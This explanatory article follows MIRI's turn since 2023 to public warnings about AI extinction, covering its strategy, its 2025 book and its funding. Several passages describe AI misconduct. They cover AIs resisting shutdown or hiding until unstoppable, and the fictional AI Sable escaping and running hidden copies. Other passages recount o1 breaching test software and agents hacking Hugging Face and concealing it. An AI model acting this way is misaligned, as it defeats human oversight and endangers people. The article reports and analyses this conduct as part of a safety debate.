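# MIRI's blunt public warnings of AI extinction since 2023: the case for them, the objections and the results

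## How MIRI went from alignment research to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. For about two decades its staff did technical research into how to build such systems safely. In 2023 MIRI changed course, and it now puts most of its effort into warning governments and the public that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. It asks for an enforced international halt to the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) until people know how to build it safely.

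Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares speak for MIRI most often. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 and remains its best-known writer. Soares, a former Google engineer, is its president and was its chief executive until Malo Bourgon succeeded him in 2023. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

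### The worry

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all mental tasks, including science, persuasion and strategy. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. MIRI thinks that companies may be close to building superintelligence and that nobody is close to achieving alignment. *The Problem*, an explainer for newcomers that MIRI published on its website in February 2025, gives the reasoning.

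The argument starts from the claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines. Within a year, AI in the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A system able to do a scientist's work would run on transistors that switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and its owners could often enlarge it just by connecting more chips.

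Such a system would also very likely behave as though it had goals. Long projects run into unforeseen problems, so a machine that can finish them has to keep steering back toward its target. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plans to get around obstacles without having any feelings about winning. For a far more capable system with a target in the real world, people who try to switch it off or rewrite its target are obstacles too. The argument doesn't depend on an instinct for self-preservation, because almost any target is easier to reach for a machine that is still running.

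The outcome then depends on which goals the AI ends up with, and this is where MIRI is most pessimistic. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts a huge quantity of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing a modern AI's behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. MIRI describes AIs made this way as "grown". Training selects for good behavior during training, which many different inner goals could produce. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

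Engineers usually remove faults of this kind by trial and error. MIRI argues that many important faults will not show up in weaker systems, and that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. Its research leadership puts the chance that AI kills all humans at upward of 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That number is a judgment, and other estimates vary a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given 10% over twenty years and more than 50%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considered the argument unproven because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, or what will happen in the years before the first superhuman system.

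### Two decades of research, and a verdict on it

MIRI's original aim was almost the reverse of its present one. According to its January 2024 mission update, Yudkowsky and his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and existential risk. In 2013 it started "Agent Foundations", theoretical work on how an idealized reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy program.

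Soares wrote in December 2020 that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI scaled its research back and spent the next two years looking for something better. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in the comments under MIRI's December 2025 fundraising post that Agent Foundations had been a clear success, and that an ambitious research push around 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

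On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was out of reach. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, according to Kraus. MIRI had not adopted this strategy, but the pessimism in the post was sincere.

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarized the post's technical idea as a proposal to maximize the log odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts as the same gain. Moving from one chance in a million to two in a million then counts as much as moving from 50% to about 67%. Someone who believes the chances are tiny can therefore still measure progress and has a reason to keep working.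 Ladish was willing to grant the premises but found the framing demotivating and depressing. In comments on the mission update almost two years later, one reader still cited the post as a reason to doubt MIRI's honesty, and another defended MIRI as candid but conceded that the post had been needlessly confusing.

### The TIME article

By early 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. In late March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that six months would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything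 like current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years or more.

His own proposal had these parts:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would come down over the years as training methods became more efficient;
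- tracking of every GPU sold, and immediate international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad.

He would have liked to exempt systems trained only on biology, and said he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

The passage that drew the most attention concerned enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for violence or for nuclear first strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky answered that he meant lawful force to enforce a treaty, that the nuclear risk he had in mind was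 retaliation by the other side, and that he still supported the taboo on first use. He granted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to strike a country that had never signed, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also said that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the article at a White House press briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). He read out the line about everyone on Earth dying and asked Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that it did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy went on. She replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place and nothing to announce (White House, 2023, *Press Briefing by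 Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*).

People already worried about AI disagreed about the piece. One commenter on a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, compared the briefing to a scene from the disaster satire *Don't Look Up* and hoped for a better ending. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was calling on governments to commit in advance to military strikes. MIRI considered the reception good news. Stewart, who writes its newsletter, noted that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week.

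### New objectives

Bourgon described the change of direction in January 2024, in his first MIRI update as chief executive. MIRI's objectives were to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI; to explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first objective; and to continue some research. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

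MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution to the alignment problem in time. It thought alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was not working on the central difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some of its researchers had expected, which suggested that dangerous systems might need few or no further breakthroughs. In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how far away artificial general intelligence was, meaning roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The median forecast was nine years, and one outlier said 52.

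MIRI also came to see a treaty as a little less hopeless. It had long thought that even a technical fix was more likely than a global agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. Then ordinary people and policymakers reacted to the argument more sensibly than MIRI had expected. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum in late 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present, including Bourgon, for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon described these events as a shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less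 likely to.

MIRI does not want the world to go without superintelligence forever, a prospect Bourgon's update calls an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those enhanced people. MIRI's research lead dissented from the shift to public warning in the same update, arguing that research was still what the organization did best over the longer term. The research lead considered technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories scarcer and more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

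### The communications plan of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its communications strategy four months later. The objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". Duleba feared that an ordinary legislative process would reduce any bill to a useless compromise. She wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, while other groups hoped to shift it. She also wrote that MIRI would speak bluntly, partly because she doubted that anything milder could motivate such large measures.

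Since no government was about to agree to a shutdown, the plan also includes a smaller request, the "off-switch". Governments and laboratories would prepare now so that they could stop dangerous AI development later if they chose to. They would need international rules and controls on computing power strong enough to halt the work, and procedures that let officials use them quickly. Because an off-switch doesn't commit anyone to a halt, it is the part of MIRI's program that a government could accept without sharing MIRI's view of the danger.

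Duleba named three audiences. The first was policymakers and their staff, because they can pass the laws. The second was the people who advise them, especially those with a background in national security, whom she credited with thinking carefully about risk. She did not expect to win over a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it necessary. The third was the general public, because elected officials want to please their voters. Most of the material would be introductory, but MIRI also meant to keep arguing with technical readers, who were best able to catch its mistakes.

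The plan sorts what MIRI publishes by how long it lasts. "Rock" content, such as a website, articles and books, stays useful for years. "Wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, follows the news. Someone might first hear of the danger on a talk show, read MIRI's website or a book, and then follow MIRI on social media, where new posts would keep the subject on their mind. Duleba wanted to begin with rock content, and listed a new website, a short book for general readers (which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025) and an online reference for detail the book would have to leave out.

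Duleba was equally specific about what MIRI would not do. It would not organize protests or grassroots campaigns, because these did not suit its strengths and other groups were already running them. Some of its staff did join protests on their own account. MIRI was also not building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because Duleba thought the most worrying ones could not be demonstrated until it was too late to act on them. And it would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

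### Staff and money

At the start of 2024 the communications team responsible for this plan was Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Three more people had joined by the end of April. *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, by Howe, one of the three, describes a slow first year. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but disagreed surprisingly widely about what would convince audiences. Veterans knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers were used to teaching less technical readers, and each group often doubted the other's approach. By spring Duleba saw the split as a major obstacle to finishing anything. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates, media requests fell somewhat from 2023, and some of the team were disappointed at how little they had published. At the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

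MIRI also set up a technical governance team, which studies how a halt could work in practice, including how one country could check what another is doing with its AI chips. By December 2025, MIRI had roughly seven full-time people in communications, counting Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI's spending stayed about the same after it shifted from research to public warning. According to its funding update at the end of 2024, it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending was highest in 2020, when the team was largest, and lowest in 2022. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including about $3.2 million for outreach.

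MIRI had relied largely on major gifts from 2020 and 2021, and it did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a public campaign. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. MIRI reported that small donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million. In 2026 its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and commentary, which gave MIRI a regular outlet for the wave content in Duleba's plan.

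## The 2025 book and the campaign around it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the short book for general readers that Duleba had planned. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025, and the British edition came out two days later. The book is about 60,000 words long. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the theory, tell one invented story of how humanity could die out, and finish with what they think governments must do.

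### The thesis

The book's title shortens a more careful sentence, which MIRI repeated in its December 2025 fundraising post. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

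Much of the political argument depends on the words "any" and "anywhere". If a careful company or a friendly government would fare no better than a reckless one, it doesn't help for the right people to build superintelligence first, and only a worldwide halt is enough.

The sentence is also a conditional, so it allows two ways to avoid extinction. Companies and governments could decline to build superintelligence, or people could learn to build it by methods they understand far better than today's. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the situation lethal by default but not hopeless. Soares's view that humanity probably has less than ten years left is a separate claim, because it also depends on how soon someone builds such a system and whether governments step in.

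### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen result. Their case begins with how companies now produce AI. Engineers start with a vast set of numbers that at first yield only gibberish. They feed in a scrap of text and have the system guess what comes next. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number would have made the right answer more likely, and adjusts it accordingly. After enough repetitions, the system can hold a conversation. MIRI refers to this process when it calls AIs "grown". The book's phrase is "grown, not crafted", and The Atlantic ran part of the chapter that explains it.

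Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that such systems come to act as though they want things. One of the book's examples is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve hidden files from other machines. The testers had left one of those machines switched off by mistake. o1 looked around the test network, found a way into the software that managed the machines, started a fresh copy of the target and retrieved the file from it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to strengthen this persistence, because persistence gets results. The example shows a model persisting with a task that people had set it. Whether training also gives an AI lasting goals of its own is a separate question, and on that they rely heavily on the comparison with human evolution that MIRI also uses in *The Problem*.

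*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers whether a superintelligence with goals nobody chose might keep people around anyway, perhaps as workers, trading partners or pets. It answers that machines could do the work more cheaply, and that a superintelligence that wanted company could design something it liked better than humans. On this argument, it would not have to hate people to wipe them out. MIRI's 2024 briefing on extinction risk compares humanity to the crabgrass on the site of a planned parking lot.

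People would presumably resist, and the book's sixth chapter argues that they would lose. It compares them to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who could not have guessed what a gun did. In an October 2026 podcast interview reported by Gioino, Soares said that if he played chess against Magnus Carlsen, he would be sure of the result but not of which piece would deliver checkmate. The 2024 briefing adds that a superintelligence would have good reason to seem useful, or to stay out of sight, until nobody could stop it, so waiting for a clear warning would probably fail. The chess comparison works well for a closed game with fixed rules, but it is less clear how far intelligence alone would take a machine that also needs factories, electricity and time. Kraus considered this question part of what remains unsettled.

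The middle of the book puts these steps into a story. A fictional AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, runs copies of itself on computers nobody is watching, and eventually releases a virus. The authors present this as one possible route and don't claim to know the real one. Soares said in the same interview that an actual escape would probably go faster.

The last step of the argument, which also appears in *The Problem*, is that engineers would get only one try. The tenth chapter compares alignment with three kinds of engineering that have gone badly wrong. Once a space probe has left Earth, no mechanic can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators can react, and the margin between working and exploding is thin. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for the rare input that breaks the design. Yudkowsky and Soares think aligning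 a superintelligence involves all of these difficulties.

The best-known plan for getting around this is to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it would already need to be aligned. This assumes that the abilities needed for useful alignment research mostly or always come with the ones that make an AI dangerous. Experiments could provide evidence for or against that assumption well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

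### What the authors ask for

The policy chapter keeps the outline of Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME and adds a numerical limit. Governments would gather all the computing power that could train more capable AI into places that international inspectors can monitor. Nobody knows how much computing power is too much, so Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit low. They suggest that no one be allowed more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. One data-center server holds about eight, whereas the leading companies train their models on many thousands. The limit would not affect home computers, but it would affect a great many university laboratories and small firms.

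They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. This is perhaps a larger demand than the limit on chips, since it would restrict what scientists may write. It follows from the same reasoning, because each gain in efficiency lets fewer chips do the same work, so a fixed limit would gradually become ineffective.

Force remains the last resort against a country that goes ahead anyway. Soares still held this view in October 2026, when he said he could imagine favoring air strikes even on Canadian data centers if Canada were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He compared this with American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites and called it the way "a nation treats a serious problem". Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

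MIRI put an annotated draft treaty on the book's website on the day of publication. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full report built around a draft international agreement. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. Because neither country would trust the other to comply, members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The agreement would ban research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make cheating easier to hide, but people could go on using existing AI. The team concedes in the report that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In follow-up posts listed in MIRI's December newsletter, the team defended its thresholds for computing power, its belief that members could enforce the terms, and its use of defensive alliances between states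 as a precedent.

The team had also compared four ways governments might handle AI that is about to surpass people, and judged a halt the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The draft agreement has a narrower purpose. It counters the claim that nobody could write down or police a halt, and it gives sympathetic officials a text to revise. It doesn't show whether the US or Chinese government wants a halt. MIRI addressed that question in a separate memo, which collects statements of interest in international AI governance from Chinese officials and other prominent figures.

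### The launch

Soares announced the book on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, in a post titled *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023, and he wrote that the time "feels ripe". He thought that lots of people were alarmed about AI and that many of them kept quiet for fear of sounding alarmist. A book from an established publisher, he thought, might break what he called a logjam. He described the book as MIRI's big push and said he did not know how many more chances there would be.

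Soares explained that orders placed before publication count toward first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the bestseller lists. Early orders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, which affects how prominently shops display the book. His publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give a good chance of making a list and 20,000 would be a big deal. He asked readers to order before the print runs of mid-June and mid-July, and to press friends and relatives to do the same.

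One reader, whose friend was terrified of AI, asked why the book was being held back for four months if the threat was so close. A MIRI employee answered that the publisher was already moving unusually fast and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer readers. Several others thought the cover looked cheap or self-published, and a former graphic designer posted alternatives.

Over the summer MIRI ran a competition to design advertisements and offered two online events to people who had preordered the book, one of them a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban. It also gathered endorsements from scientists and former national security officials. Penguin, which sold the book in Britain, called superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" in its advertising.

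On release day, MIRI asked supporters to review the book online and to buy copies that week, perhaps as Christmas presents. It had written discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help organize the groups, possibly with free copies. The book's website carried a long supplement, the online reference that Duleba had listed in 2024. The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky, and Soares went on War Room, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By early December one or both of them had also appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and on podcasts and channels as different as those of Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science educator Hank Green.

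### How far the book reached

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list of 5 October 2025. Audible and The New Yorker each included it in a list of the year's best. MIRI wrote in December that interviews and appearances by the two authors had drawn millions of views, and that journalists' reactions were often polarized. Neither its newsletter nor its fundraising post that month included the number of copies sold. In the fundraising post, MIRI wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned.

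A place on a bestseller list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects one week's sales, and MIRI had spent four months asking people who already agreed with it to concentrate their purchases in that week. Some of those buyers were ordering presents. The broadcast audiences probably included more people who were new to the subject, but a view can last a few seconds, and view counts don't show whether Soares convinced viewers or struck them as a crank.

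MIRI wrote that media coverage was not the end goal and that it seemed too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The promising signs it reported were mostly impressions: mainstream reporting on AI companies now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, friends and strangers seemed better informed, and meetings with policymakers went better than a year before. Three months after launching the book, its largest effort, MIRI still hoped to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication and argument worked.

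The year-end fundraiser tested whether people would pay for the new strategy. MIRI had enough money for about 15 months and wanted enough for 24. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the final total, including matching money, at $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the $6 million target. MIRI still counted this as the best fundraising result in its history. More than two thirds of the individual gifts by value arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on 31 December.

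About 350 people donated. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, and 195 new donors supplied the other 38%. So a good part of MIRI's old base followed it from research into public warning, and the campaign also attracted new donors, who gave less on average.

After the fundraiser, in January 2026, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The fundraiser and these two gifts total about $16.3 million, nearly four fifths of it from two people. Together they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made its plans financially secure for several years. The 195 new donors are better evidence of public enthusiasm than the $10 million.

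### 2026

MIRI planned to write less that year and to help other people use what it had written. It wanted to provide material to journalists, video makers and neighboring organizations that were warning their own audiences, because it had noticed that people listened more readily to sources they already trusted. It also wanted to respond faster to the news. The governance team would move from general questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant chips, to packages of measures that a politician could use. It had just hired Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist who had contributed to research at Epoch.

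The first big opportunity was a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened on 26 March. According to 4o4-ai's *MIRI newsletter 125*, it follows its director, Daniel Roher, as he looks into the dangers of AI while expecting a baby. Yudkowsky is among the people Roher interviews. MIRI's only part in making the film was two staff interviews, but it urged its readers to fill cinemas on the opening weekend and wrote answers to questions newcomers might have after seeing it. The filmmakers told MIRI that they had sold around 80,000 tickets in the first ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its entire run. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI conceded that the film had not reached a critical mass.

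AI StopWatch departed from MIRI's earlier approach. Its daily posts cover extinction, but also jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hoped that readers who came for the other subjects would become more willing to hear its view of the long-term danger. This approach is quite different from Duleba's plan to shatter the Overton window, and it borrows a little from people who advise starting with nearer concerns. MIRI's position did not change, and in the same months it published an article in The Hill asking the US government to lead a global halt.

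Soares continued to give many talks. He was one of six panelists in the annual Isaac Asimov debate, hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. A clip from Soares's talk at Harvard went viral on TikTok, and a survey of views before and after the talk gives a rare direct measure of persuasion. By the end of June the book was available in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions on the way.

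In July around 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had suggested organizing colleagues instead of quitting. Soares later said he was "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice. According to Gioino, Soares's warnings began to reach a wider audience with that resignation. The Hugging Face attack gave Soares some hope, because it publicly demonstrated part of his argument and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. In 2024 Duleba had doubted that such a demonstration could come in time.

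*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the anniversary of publication by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and reviewing a year dominated by these incidents. A later post on MIRI's blog, "Meeting the moment", announced that the global conversation on AI had begun. It named Coxon's resignation, the rogue agents, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI caused none of the incidents, so its contribution to the new mood is hard to isolate. The campaign may have prepared people to interpret the news as MIRI does, or the news may have changed the mood mostly by itself.

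In November MIRI launched its first mass advertising campaign, with the creative agency Don't Panic. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. Visitors read that they have accepted that AIs are already escaping control, that companies don't understand how their systems work and keep breaking safety promises, and that "this will very likely kill everyone". They can then refuse, adding their name, town and email address to a public count. The site starts with the past summer's hacking and mentions extinction only after the broken promises. In 2024 Duleba had ruled out grassroots campaigning, but a mass pledge with a mailing list comes close to it, as did MIRI's appeal in June for supporters to contact their political representatives.

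Plans for the advertisement included cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc objected that it never defines superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. It also doesn't explain why superintelligence would threaten the people and places on screen, so it stirs feeling against extinction, which everyone already opposes, rather than against the technology MIRI wants to stop. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

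## MIRI's case that candor works better than moderation

MIRI knew that telling people they will probably die could lose it political allies. During Duleba's first year there, several well-meaning people told her that MIRI should be more diplomatic. They said that succeeding in politics means staying well inside the Overton window and not risking your credibility by being weird. Duleba rejected the advice, and MIRI's 2024 strategy gives three reasons for rejecting it. Soares later argued that anyone who fears superintelligence should say so plainly, whether or not they work for MIRI.

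### The reasons in the 2024 strategy

Duleba thought no organization was speaking candidly to the public. Plenty were already building coalitions and trading favors, and many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a milder version. MIRI could add more by speaking bluntly than by joining them. This is an argument about division of labor, so it can hold even if moderation works well for everybody else. It also gets weaker as more groups speak bluntly, and by 2025 others were doing so, including the protest group PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI.

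She also thought that audiences were numb to politics as usual and could tell when someone was manipulating them. She likened political messaging to kayfabe, the wrestling term for presenting staged fights as real. MIRI would opt out and present itself as it was. Some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but it would keep its reputation for honesty. The strategy offers no evidence that people are good at spotting careful messages, and many successful politicians rely on them.

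Duleba thought the most important reason was probably how much MIRI was asking for, which ties in with her fear of compromise. A legislator who regards AI as just another industry will trade away parts of an AI bill as readily as parts of a farm bill, but one who believes AI will kill everyone, including their own children, has a reason to refuse. Duleba therefore wrote that lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand this. The argument is strong if only a worldwide halt will do. It is much weaker for someone who wants safety tests or incident reports, which a legislator can support without thinking about extinction. Much of the dispute over how to talk about AI therefore comes from disagreement about which policies to ask for.

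### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published three months before the book, Soares (2025) went further than Duleba had. Duleba was content to leave the pragmatic approach to other organizations, but Soares wrote that many people who understand the danger talk about it in a cowardly way, especially in Washington, and that such talk is useless at best and harmful at worst.

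Soares also argued that candor works better in ordinary conversation, because people are very good at picking up social cues. A speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone invites listeners to treat the belief as shameful. Listeners are more likely to take the speaker seriously, he wrote, if the threat is presented as obvious and serious. The speaker can also cite Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field, who have said there is a real problem.

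On LessWrong, one reader doubted that Soares's examples supported his advice. He answered by breaking the argument into parts. His list, in the comments under the forum copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, comes to roughly this:

1. People who fear the race to superintelligence often talk about something else, such as terrorists making bioweapons with AI, perhaps because they expect listeners to find it more palatable.
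2. Listeners often don't find it more palatable. Many are quite willing to discuss the worry that actually moves the speaker.
3. Speakers who raise their real worry while signaling that it is weird and shameful haven't given it a fair test.
4. Talking about the substitute uses up attention that the real worry needed.
5. It can confuse people who are trying to make sense of the situation.
6. It can make enemies of people who agree about the large danger and dislike the mild measures.
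7. It sounds insincere, and people notice.
8. Many speakers mistake their own discomfort at defying a consensus for a forecast that others would reject them, and this keeps them from learning from evidence that they are wrong.

Soares concluded that focusing on the palatable concern is "a pretty grave mistake".

The claim that people substitute one worry for another has some independent support. In 2023 a commenter under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), described conversations with a number of people in AI policy during a grant evaluation. The commenter thought that most of those who promoted rules against AI-designed bioweapons considered bioweapons a real danger but were more concerned about an AI takeover, and that they led with bioweapons because that concern was easier to defend.

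But a hedged statement can also be sincere. Another commenter, replying to Soares, wrote that someone who puts the chance of disaster near 25% can imagine many scenarios where a movement to stop AI makes things much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, when a great deal depended on how it ended. Listeners, perhaps including Soares, can't easily tell this kind of doubt from timidity.

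The most concrete testimony on whether milder concerns win people over more easily came from an organizer who had spent about a year at PauseAI. The organizer used to believe that people who joined over any complaint about AI would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up, and a few media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organizer now wanted PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it did. This account is useful because it comes from somebody who tried the milder approach and changed course, but it includes no comparison to show whether the same artists would have ignored a warning about extinction too.

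The charge of insincerity arises when the proposed remedy seems too mild for the stated danger. Listeners who hear that everyone is about to die, and then hear a request for annual paperwork, suspect another motive. Soares believes this happened with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on AI safety reports, though a friend who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson. Soares noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, now vice president, talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies. He concluded that politicians had not understood that the subject was extinction.

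Two of his claims are hard to test. If an embarrassed delivery doesn't count as a fair trial of blunt speech, an advocate can blame almost any failure on the speaker's lack of confidence. His point that people who are uncomfortable standing out will expect too much rejection also applies in reverse, because people who enjoy defying a consensus may expect too little.

### Plain content and polite manner

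Soares used "cowardice" to mean leaving things unsaid. He acknowledged that speakers who seem arrogant or overconfident can annoy listeners and cause a backlash. A speaker can be courageous in his sense and still tell a senator that they needn't agree, offer to go through the reasons at any time, and work with them in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

In his examples, a courageous speaker might say that the race toward superintelligence "is ridiculously risky and I don't think humanity should be doing it", or "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." A cowardly one might say that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons, or that even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves attention because the consequences would be so large.

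Soares's test is whether speakers have named what they see as the core of the situation and said how dire it looks to them. The remark on bioweapons is true, and it fails the test only if the speaker believes superintelligence is the pressing danger and hasn't said so. It would be candid coming from someone who considered bioweapons the main threat. Soares would even give credit to the head of an AI company who said that all such companies should ideally shut down, but that he was building superintelligence anyway because he expected to do it better than the next person. Soares thought the statement would be courageous, though the action was perhaps a bit cowardly.

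He is also suspicious of the word "risk" because people generally use it for unlikely outcomes. He wrote that if a car is hurtling toward a cliff, a passenger who suggests talking about "gravity risks" instead of shouting "stop" is being a bit cowardly. One reader noticed that the courageous examples were all in the first person, which leaves the listener free to disagree, while the cowardly ones pressed the listener to go along.

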